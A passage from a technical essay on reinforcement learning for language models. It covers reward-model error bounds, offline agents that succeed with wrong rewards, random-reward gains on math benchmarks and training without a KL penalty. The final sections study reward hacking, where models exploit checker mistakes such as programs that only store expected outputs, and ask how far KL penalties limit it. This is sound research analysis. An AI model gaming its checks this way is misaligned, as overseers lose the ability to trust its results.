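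In the coverage bound, the reward model's error is an average over the reference policy's answers. Huang and colleagues, who use this definition in their analysis of best-of-N sampling, point out that developers can keep the error small by training the reward model on judgments of those answers. Many developers instead use public preference data that other language models wrote. The bound then needs the ratio of π to the distribution of the judged answers, π_data, in place of the ratio to the reference:

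E_π |r̂ − r| ≤ √( C_data · ε_data² ), where C_data is the average of π(y)/π_data(y) over answers from π

Suppose the reference model gives some answer 10% of the time, but that answer makes up only 1 in 100,000 of the judged answers. A policy identical to the reference has a KL divergence of zero, yet its C_data is at least 0.1²/0.00001, or 1,000. If the root-mean-square error on the judged answers is 0.1, the error bound is at least about 3.2. That is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reward model could be wrong about the answer before optimization starts.

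The 2019 dialogue bots had this mismatch, as did Alpaca-7B in Dai and colleagues' experiments. The simplest fix is to collect comparisons on the reference model's own answers, so the two distributions match at the start of training. They diverge again as training changes the policy, and then only new comparisons or a penalty tied to the reward model's data can help.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

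The critic for the Hopper task was trained from scratch, using only a million steps from that task. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so it can recognize that two differently worded answers make the same point, and it may score an answer correctly even if the preference data contains nothing like it.

For example, Huang, Li and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which reward models trained on judgments in one language gave useful guidance in another. A strict support constraint would have given nearly every word in the new language the lowest possible value. Results within a single language are more mixed. ArmoRM remained a good guide even among thousands of sampled answers to school mathematics questions. But the smaller reward models that Dai and colleagues tested became much less accurate once an answer contained unsupported words.

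A reward model can score most unfamiliar answers correctly and still mislead an optimizer, which selects only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose one unfamiliar answer in 1,000 is worth 0.9 and is scored correctly, one in 100 is scored 0.9 by mistake, and the rest correctly receive lower scores. The reward model is then right about 99% of unfamiliar answers, but only 9% of those it scores 0.9 are worth that much. If a familiar answer is worth 0.5 and the mistaken ones are worth nothing, the familiar answer is a better choice than an unfamiliar one scored 0.9. If mistakes were a hundred times rarer, 91% of the high-scoring answers would be scored correctly, and rejecting them would mean losing the best answers available.

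The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how often the highest-scoring unfamiliar answers are wrong, which developers can measure by having people judge a sample of them. Huang, Li and colleagues use a related idea to choose among several reward models of unknown quality. They train a policy on each one, estimate how often its answers beat those of the policy they are currently training, and learn from the most successful. In theory this speeds up early learning if at least one reward model is good, even if no one knows in advance which. They tested the approach on summarization with small T5 models.

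### Offline agents that succeed with wrong rewards

A pretrained model is also already competent, unlike an untrained agent, so good results after optimization need not come from the reward. In offline reinforcement learning, too, agents can do well without a correct reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained around 16,000 offline agents with five algorithms. For many of these agents, they replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. On several Hopper datasets, the resulting policies still outperformed the policy that had gathered the data, and some outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

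Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a helpful bias in the data. Recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contains nothing that happens after a fall. Suppose reversed rewards give each hop −0.5, γ is 0.99, and a pessimistic agent assigns a value of −100 to anything outside the data. Hopping forever is worth −50, while falling after ten steps is worth about −95 because the fall leads outside the data. The agent therefore stays upright even though it loses reward with every hop, and staying upright is most of what Hopper requires.

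They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent roughly maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data over the long term. If every way of staying within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. Offline learning can therefore succeed if either the reward is right or the data is biased in this way.

The effect disappears when the data lacks the bias. Every recorded HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. They also did worse than agents with true rewards on Hopper data from many different policies, which includes many ways to stay upright without moving forward well. CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every dataset for another walking robot. A good score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that an algorithm used the reward well,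 and Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control.

The nearest equivalent for language models is to penalize unfamiliar answers without using any reward. Yu, Wu and Block found that this penalty alone raised accuracy in their best-of-N experiments.

### Language models that improve with random rewards

A more surprising result comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer instead of a reward model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on several deliberately poor rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

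| An answer earns 1 if | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | +29.1 |
| it matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| it matches a common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it puts a final answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The spurious rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and some of those models got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something the Qwen model already did well. It wrote Python code to work through the problem in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in as many as 95.6% of its answers.

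If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this switch would have raised overall accuracy to 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points. Code can therefore explain about half of the improvement from random rewards. The true share could be smaller, because the model may have chosen code for easier problems. Still, making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so code seems to help.

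A coin-toss reward doesn't favor code, so Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in GRPO's clipping rule. This rule stops rewarding the model for raising a word's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. A word with a probability of 0.85 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1, while a word at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Random updates might therefore favor whatever the model already tends to write.

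### Attempts to reproduce and explain the gains

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the MATH-500 gains but concluded that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, it completed the text word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It never did so on problems published later. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

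The starting score is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, so part of the apparent gain came from the model adjusting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers with official and standardized results. They argue that training should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no weight updates.

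Clipping may not be the cause either. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words during training, and calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less than the ordinary update. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. With random rewards, a distilled Llama model also improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. This weakens the idea that only Qwen benefits, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because the Llama model's base and its teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

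Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of G sampled answers are right, random rewards give the correct answers n(G − n)/G less credit on average than accurate rewards would. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 when 8 are right and 3 when 12 are right. However, it is also 3 when 4 are right, so a stronger model doesn't always lose less. The formula also can't explain why accuracy would rise, because random rewards give correct answers no extra credit on average.

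Chance may matter more than the early results suggested. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, two algorithms that closely follow the true gradient left accuracy flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the initially more likely one. This supports some version of the original explanation.

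Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested one model, OLMo-2-7B, on synthetic problems at many stages of its training. Random rewards did little during pretraining but could produce large gains once the model entered mid-training, a later stage with more selective and task-focused data. They also trained a model from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards. When the later model had written the answers, the earlier model gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must come from the models, since the training signal was the same.

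Memorized problems can't account for these gains, but the largest gains should be interpreted cautiously. In one run the later model rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain in that group of runs was only 4.5 points. Picking out the successful run required checking its answers against correct labels. The averages may also overstate the benefit, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5.

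In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random strings contain no mathematics to learn, so the training seems to have made a skill the model already had easier to use.

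*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. *Mirage or Method?* links these results to whether the model can already solve the task in several attempts. In all of these explanations, the starting model matters, so the gains look like the "survival instinct" of offline agents.

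Pretrained language models resemble offline agents only to a limited extent. Offline agents can do well when every reward is zero, because pessimism still keeps them inside the data. When Shao and colleagues gave every answer a reward of zero, GRPO had no signal to learn from and the Qwen model didn't change. Offline agents can also cope with reversed rewards, while the language models of Wu and colleagues collapsed. A competent starting point alone doesn't protect a model from a reward that consistently favors bad answers, but it does make better benchmark scores weak evidence of a good reward, as Shao and colleagues stressed in their revised abstract of February 2026. Training the same model on random rewards several times would show how much of a gain depends on the reward.

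### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent methods for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it from GRPO. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, later did the same. Chen and colleagues also set the penalty's weight to zero in their main experiments.

Checking answers with a program removes one reason for the KL penalty. A reward model may become unreliable far from the reference model, but a program can still verify a sum however unusual the working. The penalty can also hinder long reasoning. Suppose the trained model's log-probabilities differ from the reference's by an average of 0.01 per word. The KL divergence is then 3 for a 300-word answer and 100 for a 10,000-word one. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the standard RLHF objective deducts 0.03 from the short answer and 1 from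 the long one, which equals the full reward for a correct answer. The usual version of GRPO reduces this problem by averaging the penalty over the words, but the penalty still discourages new ways of reasoning.

Without the penalty, clipping slows each update but doesn't limit how far the model moves in total. If a rare word's probability rises by 20% in each of 50 rounds, the word ends up about 9,000 times as likely as before.

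The errors that matter are then mistakes in the checker, such as accepting a program that only stores the expected outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty keeps cheating rare only if the reference model rarely cheats and the permitted divergence is small, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Suppose the reference model exploits the checker in one answer in 1,000. A KL divergence of 0.1 allows this share to rise to at most 3.7%, but a divergence of 5 allows it to reach 80%. Long reasoning can easily require a divergence above 5, and a penalty weak enough to permit that would offer little protection against cheating.

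The pretrained skills that let a model improve with little guidance can also help it find and exploit a checker's mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn it from rewards. Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, whereas Qwen models of similar size did not.

Dropping the penalty is much riskier when the reward comes from a learned model, as it was when Xu and colleagues trained a summarization model without a penalty. A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The best policy after one stage is proportional to π_ref · e^(r̂/β), and using it as the next reference gives π_ref · e^(2r̂/β), so k stages are equivalent to a single stage with weight β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward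 Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found similar reward model scores either way, but significantly higher true reward with the resets. Training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can therefore differ in how much the policy exploits a learned reward.
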